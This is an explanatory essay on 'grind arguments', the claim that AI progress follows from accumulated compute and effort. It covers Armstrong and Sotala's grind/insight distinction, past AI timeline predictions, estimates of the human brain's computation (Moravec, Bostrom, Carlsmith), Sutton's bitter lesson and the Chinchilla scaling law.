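# Grind arguments: whether AI progress reduces to accumulated compute and effort

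## What a grind argument is and what it assumes

A grind argument is an argument that AI will reach some level, usually human level, once people have accumulated enough computing power, data and engineering work. Someone who accepts it can work out a date from the growth of those inputs without knowing how the finished system will operate. In the 1990s, forecasters who reasoned this way often estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, or counted its neurons and synapses, and then worked out the year in which computers would catch up. Later forecasters have tended to start from the computing power used to train AI models, but they reason in the same way.

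The terms "grind" and "insight" come from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which sorted several decades of AI predictions by the reasoning behind them. Some predictors expected AI to come from grind, meaning a great deal of hard work and money. Others thought it would take insight, meaning new and unexpected ideas that open up the field. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) tightened the definition of grind to the application of work and resources to a problem "with the confidence that these will accomplish the goal". By this standard, a thousand engineers working on a problem that nobody knows how to solve are not grinding, because they have no assurance that more work will solve it. A footnote adds that the distinction is "one of degree".

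Both papers use "AI" in an older sense, to mean a machine whose cognitive performance is comparable to a human's. The less ambiguous modern term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks.

### The three premises

Written out in full, a grind argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Threshold: some amount of resources is enough to build AGI.
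2. Growth: the resources available to AI developers grow at a predictable rate.
3. No missing insight: developers can turn those resources into AGI without a new and unexpected idea.

Conclusion: AGI arrives close to the date on which the available resources pass the threshold.

Forecasters often give no argument for the premise that no insight is missing. Armstrong and Sotala made this criticism of what they called the "Moore's law hence AI" type of prediction, in which a forecaster picks a level of computing power and extends Moore's law until it reaches that level. Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, which the engineer Gordon Moore described in 1965; people also use the name loosely for similar doublings in processing speed or storage. Armstrong and Sotala accepted such reasoning only where the forecaster had shown that AI requires no new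 insights, a step they found "often absent from the argument". They thought predictions about whole brain emulation, the plan to scan a brain and run a working model of it on a computer, were among the few that made the case convincingly.

The omission is easy to make because the threshold premise already seems to include what is missing. If a brain performs N operations per second, then N operations per second are enough for intelligence when arranged correctly, but engineers with a machine that fast may not know the arrangement. Moore's law can only predict when that much computing power will be available. As Armstrong and colleagues pointed out, anyone who reads such a forecast still has to trust the forecaster's opinion that this level of computing power will lead to AI.

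It can be hard to tell, even afterwards, which premise failed. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College working on machines that use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems that summer. Armstrong and colleagues reexamined the proposal and found it careful, well decomposed and backed by people as expert as anyone alive. It was also badly wrong, and they judged in 2014 that nobody had yet completed the tasks it listed. One reading is that the organisers had allotted labour to a problem that needed new ideas. But the IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had only 73,728 bits of memory, so a believer in grind can reply that the resources were too small by many factors of ten.

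### Units for the resources

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP measures an amount of computation and is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, which measures speed. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, performs 10^22 FLOP. Training compute is the total FLOP that developers use to train a model. It is separate from the FLOP/s needed to run the finished model, so an estimate of the brain's speed is not enough to work out how much computation it would take to train a machine to the same level.

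As developers improve their methods, they need less training compute to reach a given level of performance. This reduction is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress since some base year. If methods have become four times as efficient since then, a training run of 10^24 FLOP counts as 4 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. Modern grind arguments often measure resources in effective compute, and they rely on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute.

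A grind argument that uses effective compute counts some of developers' ideas as part of its growth premise. Whether that is legitimate depends on whether those ideas arrive as steadily as chips do.

### Why work is easier to date than ideas

Armstrong and Sotala thought people were quite good at predicting grind. Project managers can often estimate how long a project will take, at least when they are not directly involved. Release dates for video games tend to be optimistic but are seldom absurd, even though games require a lot of creative design and art. Moore's law was their extreme case. Many engineers in many fields contribute to it, and one team's delay offsets another's lucky break, so the average is a fairly smooth exponential.

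Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem. Predicting AI progress could be even harder, because nobody can list the insights it might require, whereas the Riemann hypothesis is clearly stated and lacks only a proof.

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, helps show why the difference is one of degree. Suppose that AGI takes k advances, one after another, and that they arrive independently and at random at an average rate of r per year. The expected wait for one advance is 1/r years, and the standard deviation, the typical size of the forecast error, is also 1/r. The expected wait for all k advances is k/r. The standard deviation grows more slowly than the expected wait because some long waits are offset by short ones. The variances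 sum to k/r², so the standard deviation is √k/r, and dividing it by the expected wait gives a relative error of 1/√k.

The table holds the expected wait at 20 years and varies only the number of advances.

| Advances (k) | Rate per year (r) | Relative error | Middle 80% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 100% | 2.1 to 46.1 years |
| 10 | 0.5 | 32% | 12.4 to 28.4 years |
| 100 | 5 | 10% | 17.5 to 22.6 years |

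A single famous conjecture belongs in the top row, and Moore's law belongs in the bottom row or below it. The arithmetic doesn't provide a cutoff between insight and grind.

However, one rare advance makes the forecast poor even if all the others are routine. Suppose a programme needs 99 advances that arrive at five a year, plus one idea with an expected wait of 20 years. Its expected length is about 40 years, with a standard deviation of about 20 years, nearly all of which comes from the one idea. Armstrong and Sotala allowed for a more favourable case, in which any one of several insights would lead to AI. In the model, m such routes cut the expected wait from 1/r to 1/(mr), but the relative error stays at 100%.

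The model also probably makes grind look more predictable than it is. It treats the advances as independent, but a recession or a chip shortage would delay many of them at once. It also assumes that k and r are known. If forecasters know r only to within a factor of two, the time needed is uncertain by a factor of two, however large k is.

The Riemann hypothesis is no longer a safe example of an unsolved problem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem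 as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The episode supports Armstrong and Sotala on the narrow question of dates. Anthropic had said in August that an unreleased Claude had improved a long-standing result related to the hypothesis. Even so, Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* quoted Brian Conrey, a leading specialist, as saying in November that he "really did not see this coming at all". But Claude is a product of accumulated computing power, data and engineering. If systems like it can supply insights, then grind is one way of getting insight, and the argument no longer has to assume that no insight is missing. It need only assume that developers can reach the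 point at which their machines can find the rest.

One proof is weak evidence for that. It is unclear which ideas came from Alpöge and which from Claude, and Alpöge has said that he has not yet mastered all the mathematics involved. It is also unclear how much of the proof's length was necessary. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the written version at 60,000 pages and notes that another mathematician, after more than a decade of work, claims a proof in under 1,000. Also, a computer can check a proof line by line, but nobody has a comparable check for a missing idea about intelligence.

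### The record of dated predictions

On behalf of Armstrong and Sotala, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and collected 257 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint where the predictor gave a range. The dates varied widely. Leaving out those beyond 2100, Armstrong and colleagues calculated a standard deviation of 26 years, and over a third of the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern.

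That cluster is hard to explain if forecasters calculated these dates by projecting a steady trend to a fixed threshold. The calculation would give a fixed calendar year, so a forecast made ten years later should be ten years closer to it. For *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates and doubtful entries, added some missing predictions, and ended with 65. Predictions made before and after 2000 were about equally far ahead of the dates they were made. That looks more like habit than calculation, although the comparison is weak because most of the predictions fell within twenty years of one another and different people may have had different thresholds in mind.

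The 2012 paper's more famous finding, that experts predicted no differently from non-experts, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible answers. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong re-counted by occupation, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. AI Impacts found an 18-year gap between the median dates predicted by AGI researchers and other AI researchers since 2000, though the groups had only 13 and 16 people.

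So the groups do differ, but this does not show that any of them is more accurate, and the database gives no sign that experts are. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) conceded the mistake but still concluded that experts predict AI timelines badly. He cited their wide disagreement, the many failed past predictions, and the psychology of expertise, which gives little reason to expect skill at this task.

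### Moore's law in altered histories

The growth premise is better supported, although nobody can fully explain why Moore's law held. In *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*, Armstrong (2012) devised a check for trends that forecasters extend without knowing the cause. The tester imagines a plausible alternative history in which something the model ignores went differently. The model fails if this change would alter the trend, and therefore the prediction, but not the real outcome, or if it would alter the outcome but not the trend.

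Armstrong first tried this test on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who uses the intervals between past transformations, such as farming and industry, to predict when the next one will come, probably through AI or brain emulation. A different climate could have delayed farming by a very long time without making brains any harder to emulate. The model's predicted dates would then shift for no good reason, which Armstrong counted as a failure.

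He could find nothing comparable for Moore's law. Intel might have gone bankrupt early, silicon might have been scarce, or engineers might never have discovered photolithography, the technique of printing circuits with light. It was not clear that any of these changes would have stopped the doublings. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the law depends mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes.

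A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the test merely favors large samples. Hanson's pattern has about four instances and Moore's law about 25, and any pattern that had held 25 times would look robust. A trend can also pass the test because people understand it too poorly to imagine how it would break. Armstrong partly conceded this when he wrote that some trivial change might derail Moore's law without anyone knowing which.

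Kurzweil's forecasting record offers some separate support for extrapolating computing trends. In 1999 he published predictions for 2009, mostly projections of exponential trends in computing. Nine volunteers later assessed them, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Armstrong and colleagues considered this impressive, given how specific many of the predictions were.

The step from computers to AGI does much worse under the same test. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns treats evolution, technology and computing as one accelerating process. In discussing it, Armstrong noted that we can imagine much earlier AIs if we suppose that important insights had come earlier. The same objection applies to "Moore's law hence AI". Unless the forecaster can show that AI needs no crucial idea, shifting such an idea by twenty years would shift the arrival of AI too, even if the history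 of chips stayed the same.

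## How much computation a human brain performs

The human brain is the only undisputed example of human-level intelligence, so forecasters often use its computation as the threshold in a grind argument. A brain doesn't perform floating-point operations, so they have to measure something else, such as its number of synapses or its power use, and convert that to FLOP. Most figures in AI forecasts lie between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second, but some serious estimates exceed 10^21.

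### Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists know roughly what the retina does, and programmers had already written robot-vision software for similar jobs, so he could compare the two.

Moravec gave the arithmetic in a 1998 book chapter, *Power and Presence*. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying information about edges or motion in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images per second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. The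 best experimental supercomputers of 1998 reached a few times 10^12. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the required power in the 2020s.

Scaling is the weak step in the calculation. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* quotes a later version that compares weights and gets a factor of 75,000, so the choice between volume and weight makes little difference. The estimate's accuracy depends on whether a gram of cortex does about as much computing as a gram of retina, and whether the vision programs did everything the retina does.

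The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended Moravec's scaling from the retina to the whole brain in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). Detecting edges is a low-level task that evolution has probably optimised well, so he expected the retina to have, if anything, less redundancy than the cortex. Moravec's figure would then be too high for the brain as a whole.

Bostrom also made his own estimate, from 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second. He treated this as roughly the most that a brain simulation could need and Moravec's 10^14 as the least. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, as he assumed, supercomputers would reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024.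 He thought AI researchers might wait up to another decade for access to machines that fast.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2020) collects many estimates, including several by Ray Kurzweil. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations per second each and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Under Bostrom's growth assumptions, supercomputers would reach that figure between about 2011 and 2018. In 2005 Kurzweil gave estimates of 10^14 and 10^15, based on simulations of hearing and of the cerebellum, and an upper bound of 10^19 for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce someone's personality. The upper bound allows 1,000 calculations for each signal that arrives at a synapse.

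The agreement among these numbers is only weak evidence that they are right, because an error in their shared method would affect all of them. Carlsmith found about ten published estimates that multiply the number of synapses by firing rates. They range from 10^12 to 10^17 and differ mainly in the values they use.

The hardware forecasts were fairly accurate. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, passing Moravec's estimate within the predicted window. He added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

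### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. He tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can perform, rather than the minimum needed. The brain demonstrates one way of performing these tasks, but other ways may need less computation, so a forecaster who assumes that computers must first match the brain could predict too late a date for when they will perform them.

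His main approach, the mechanistic method, adds up the FLOP/s needed to model the signals that brain cells send one another. The idea is that processes inside a cell affect behaviour only by changing the signals it sends, so a model can skip any that don't change them. This gave an estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Moravec's functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a program can already do and scales the program's computation up to the whole brain. Eric Drexler applied it in 2019 to neural networks for image recognition, speech recognition and translation, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's capacity. Carlsmith gave such estimates less weight because nobody is sure of everything the visual cortex does, and because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Newer neural networks that predict the output of retinal cells also point to higher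 numbers than Moravec's, though Carlsmith considered this weak evidence.

The brain's energy use sets an upper limit on how much it can compute. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain uses roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Anders Sandberg's 2016 calculation, which Carlsmith cites, uses a smaller energy per bit and gives about 2 × 10^22, a difference that hardly matters on this scale.

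Real neurons seem to operate far below the limit. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Dividing the limit by those factors gives very roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bit operations per second. This is close to the mechanistic range, but a bit operation is not a FLOP, and the match may be a coincidence.

Carlsmith thought the computation needed to match the brain was unlikely to exceed the energy limit, although he did not consider the argument conclusive. It could fail because Landauer's principle constrains what the brain does physically, and a digital computer may need many operations to imitate a chemical process that uses little energy.

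The communication method estimates the brain's computation from how fast information moves around it. AI Impacts estimated this speed in traversed edges per second, a measure engineers use for supercomputers, and got 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14. The few computers it checked had about 1.7 × 10^9 traversed edges per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If brains have the same ratio, a brain is equivalent to about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. There is no obvious reason to expect that ratio in brains, and Carlsmith reported the estimate without vetting it.

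Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software. He saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These are one person's subjective probabilities. His training is in philosophy, neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and he suspected that the experts he spoke to favored lower numbers than the field as a whole.

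### One estimate worked through

A spike is the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends when it fires, and a synapse is a junction where the spike affects another neuron. The mechanistic method mainly multiplies the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second by the FLOP needed to model each arrival.

| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10 |
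| Average spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10,000 |

The FLOP per spike contributes more to the spread than either of the other factors, and it has the least measurement behind it. The low value treats a spike as a single addition, which raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. The number added need not be precise, since most estimates Carlsmith found put synapse strength at about five bits or fewer, and he guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would do. The high value of 100 includes the 40 FLOP that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allotted to capture how a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The other 60 allow for anything else that might matter.

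If computing speed doubles every 12 to 18 months, a factor of 10,000 shifts the forecast date by 13 to 20 years.

The firing rate explains most of the gap between this estimate and Bostrom's. He assumed 100 signals per second. With one signal per second, his 2.5 × 10^17 would have been 2.5 × 10^15. The best evidence for a low rate is the brain's energy supply. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for its neurons to average about 0.16 spikes per second. By his figures, an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body does. Direct recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. One estimate is that more than 90% of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

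Carlsmith budgeted FLOP for a synapse only when a spike arrives, a choice that the table doesn't show but that matters more than any single row. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, the total is 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP per second at one FLOP per synapse per step, and 10^19 to 10^20 at 100 FLOP. Carlsmith's choice seems reasonable because a synapse with a fixed strength has nothing to compute between spikes. It would be wrong if important variables inside the synapse keep changing during that time.

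Learning adds uncertainty to estimates of the brain's computation. Synapses change strength with experience, and neuroscientists do not agree on the rule they follow. Simple rules take 3 to 5 FLOP per update. In artificial networks, the usual training methods roughly double the computation in each pass. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which did not change his overall range. He said this was among his least certain steps.

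The brain has other ways of signalling, but most of them seem to take much less computation to model. Neuropeptides, for instance, are chemical messengers that drift between cells and affect whole groups of them, and it can take around 400 spikes to release one packet. Glia, the brain cells that are not neurons, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy.

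### How complicated is one neuron?

A model of the brain also has to determine when each neuron fires. This may take substantial computation even though there are far fewer neurons than synapses, because a neuron model may need updating a thousand times a second or more, while a typical synapse receives a spike once every second to ten seconds. The next table, based on Carlsmith's figures, shows how much computation several neuron models would require for 10^11 neurons.

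| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 per 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich spiking model | 13 per 1 ms | 1.3 × 10^4 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 per 0.1 ms | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^17 |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 2 × 10^7 per 1 ms | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a set of equations for the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane. Eugene Izhikevich designed a model to reproduce the same firing patterns with about a hundredth of the computation. Carlsmith thought Hodgkin–Huxley was more detailed than necessary and used it for his high estimate. Simpler models have predicted neurons' spikes fairly well in many experiments, but often with neurons in a dish or under artificial stimulation, and nobody knows how accurate the predictions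 have to be. A model could match most of a neuron's spikes and still miss the ones that matter for the task.

Dendrites are the main reason to think that these models leave too much out. They are the branching extensions through which a neuron receives most of its input. Inputs that arrive close together on a branch can interact, and branches can produce spikes of their own, but simple models treat dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body. In one set of recordings from live animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

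Dario Amodei, who then advised Open Philanthropy and now heads Anthropic, suggested why non-linear operations in dendrites might not add much computation. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one non-linear operation to the sum, it uses 1,010 FLOP, counting 1 FLOP per addition and 10 per non-linear operation. If it instead has ten dendritic branches that each do this with 100 inputs, and the cell body then does the same with the ten results, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, there cannot be more non-linear operations than inputs, so the total can rise by a factor of about 11 at most.

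The argument is weaker when spikes are rare. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, gets about one spike per millisecond, so Carlsmith allows about one FLOP per millisecond for its synapses. If a model had to recompute 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond, however few spikes arrived, it could easily need 100 or 1,000 times as much compute.

The most striking evidence that a single neuron performs a lot of computation comes from a 2020 preprint by David Beniaguev and colleagues. They fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed biophysical simulation of one type of cortical neuron and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which predicted spikes at millisecond resolution and accounted for 94.6% of the variance in the voltage at the cell body. When they removed the effect of one kind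 of receptor, the NMDA receptor, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, so most of the difficulty came from that receptor.

Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network requires about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. If each neuron really required that much computation, his central estimate would be too low by a factor of about two million.

The network built by Beniaguev and colleagues may overstate how much computation a neuron performs. They described it as an upper bound, since a smaller network might do as well, and released their data so that others could look for one. They also aimed to match every spike and the voltage very precisely, and the brain may not need that precision for its tasks. An earlier version of the paper reported that the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation it imitated, so much of the biophysical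 detail had already proved unnecessary. However, the simulation also simplifies a living cell, and a real neuron could be harder to predict.

A system can also be hard to predict without being able to do useful computation. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but cannot do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing a cortical neuron's computational ability directly, by teaching a single neuron to do something that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

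### Counting at the wrong level

An estimate based on counting parts can also be far too high. Carlsmith showed this by applying the mechanistic method to Nvidia's V100, an AI chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors that runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. The estimate is too high by a factor of 200,000 because each useful operation requires many transistors.

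Synapses may be more like transistors than like useful operations. Neurons are noisy, and the brain often seems to use large groups of them to represent one quantity, which a digital computer could store as a single number. In recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables can describe most of the activity. Carlsmith said he would have investigated this first if he had had more time, and he thought the resulting estimates might be much lower than 10^13 to 10^17.

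The analogy is limited because engineers designed the V100 and know which level of description to use, whereas a neuroscientist who averages over groups of neurons may discard something the brain relies on. That possibility is a reason to doubt the bottom of the range, comparable to the doubts that the energy limit and the single-neuron results raise about the top. A central figure near 10^15 seems defensible if it is treated as an estimate rather than a measurement.

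### Why matching the brain's speed did not produce AI

By 2020, existing hardware could match most of these estimates. Carlsmith put the price of a V100 at about $10,000. Ten of them, for about $100,000, would provide the 10^15 FLOP/s that he thought more likely than not to be enough. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion and ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, exceeded the top of his main range, and later machines are faster. Only the highest estimates were far beyond 2020 hardware, since 10^21 FLOP/s would have taken 2,500 Fugakus.

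As well as speed, a machine needs enough memory to store the state of the system and enough bandwidth to move it to the processors. When Izhikevich ran a simulation on the scale of a human brain, the bottleneck was memory, rather than speed as Bostrom had expected. Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes required to hold the synaptic strengths, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

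A bigger problem for the early forecasts is that the brain's FLOP/s figure leaves out the compute needed for training. Developers train a model by running it many times and adjusting it as they go. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, played 4.9 million games against itself during training. A computer as fast as a brain could therefore take far too long to train a program as capable as a brain. Later forecasters use the brain's speed as one input to an estimate of training compute, which also requires assumptions about how much experience the system needs.

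Training changes the argument in one respect because, as Carlsmith observed, it turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. A forecaster who includes the computation needed for training is therefore estimating at least part of what it takes to produce the software, which Moravec and Bostrom had to treat separately. The forecaster still has to assume that the chosen training method will produce the required abilities.

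Moravec and Bostrom both knew that hardware was not enough. Moravec's *Power and Presence* opens by claiming that growth in computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines, and he argued for this from history. For several decades AI researchers worked with about one million instructions per second, roughly the level of an insect on his scale, because their budgets shrank as fast as computers became cheaper. He thought this explained why the field had stagnated. He also thought the pioneers, including Dartmouth's John McCarthy, had gone wrong by copying only the conscious surface of thought, when most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power and stored knowledge.

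In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec allowed that a shortage of concepts could seem a plausible explanation for why programs failed to reason. But he called that explanation "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data per second, enough to overwhelm the computers of the time whatever program they ran.

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998) hosts an exchange in which Robin Hanson challenged Moravec: if the typical researcher's computer determines the rate of progress, why not fire most of the researchers and give supercomputers to the rest? Moravec held that computing power was the limiting factor "under current circumstances". A grind argument requires a stronger claim, because a shortage of hardware can explain why AI failed in 1975 without showing that AI will succeed once the shortage ends.

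Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years, until 2012, to learn enough about the brain's starting structure and learning rules for engineers to copy them in software. He thought there might be only two or three such rules. In 2020 Carlsmith still found no consensus on how the brain learns. Bostrom's time window for the hardware was reasonable, but he also wrote that backpropagation, a method for training artificial neural networks by working backwards from their errors, did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train the largest AI systems.

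Even complete access to a working machine may not reveal its program. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter any part of it. They found interesting patterns in the data but no meaningful description of how the chip processes information.

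## What more computation has bought in AI systems

In recent years developers have learned to predict, within limits, how much a model will improve if they use more computation to train it. Those predictions are the strongest modern support for grind arguments.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known statement of the view. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Computer Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs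 with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

His explanation is that the available computing power hardly changes over a single research project, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. Over a longer period, computation gets far cheaper, and the added knowledge tends to make the program harder to scale up.

Sutton's claim is about which methods win, and it doesn't follow that more computation is enough. Each success he cites needed a method that could use the extra computation, such as hidden Markov models for speech or self-play for Go. He wrote that speech and the other fields advanced when computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". His examples are all successes, so they don't show how many general, computation-intensive methods failed.

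*The scaling hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) makes the stronger claim that intelligence comes from simple neural units and learning algorithms once developers apply them to varied experience on a large enough scale. If so, no fundamental insight is missing. The essay was a response to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It argues that "neural nets absorb data & compute" and generalise better as their problems get harder.

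Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson. In *Richard Sutton* (Patel, 2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that language models use massive computation but said they also build in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the lesson. He also called the lesson an empirical observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next.

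Sutton has since cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. In IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, he said that more computing power helps but is not the core of intelligence, and that AI still needs breakthroughs. He gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance within fifteen. So although people cite his essay in support of scaling and he expects AGI fairly soon, he rejects the premise that it needs no new insights.

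### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of a text. A token is a word or part of a word. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next.
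- E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The fitted value was 1.69, which corresponds to choosing among about five equally likely tokens.
- N is the number of parameters. A (406.4) and α (0.34) determine how much error comes from the model's limited size.
- D is the number of tokens in training. B (410.7) and β (0.28) determine how much error comes from limited training.

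The last two terms make up the reducible error, the part that scaling can remove.

Training compute, C, is about 6ND FLOP (floating-point operations) for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N FLOP. Working backwards from the error to adjust the parameters takes about another 4N FLOP per token.

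Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase N and D in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The table starts from Chinchilla and applies the published formula to larger compute budgets.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible error | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
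| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.175 | 1.865 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 1.814 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.088 | 1.778 |
| 10,000 times | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.062 | 1.752 |

Ten times the compute allows about 3.16 times the parameters and 3.16 times the tokens. The size term then shrinks by a factor of 3.16^0.34, or 1.48, and the data term by 3.16^0.28, or 1.38. Their sum, the reducible error, falls by about 30%. Each further tenfold increase in compute removes a similar share of the remainder, so halving the reducible error takes nearly 100 times the compute. The total loss falls by only 4% with the first tenfold increase, because most of it is E.

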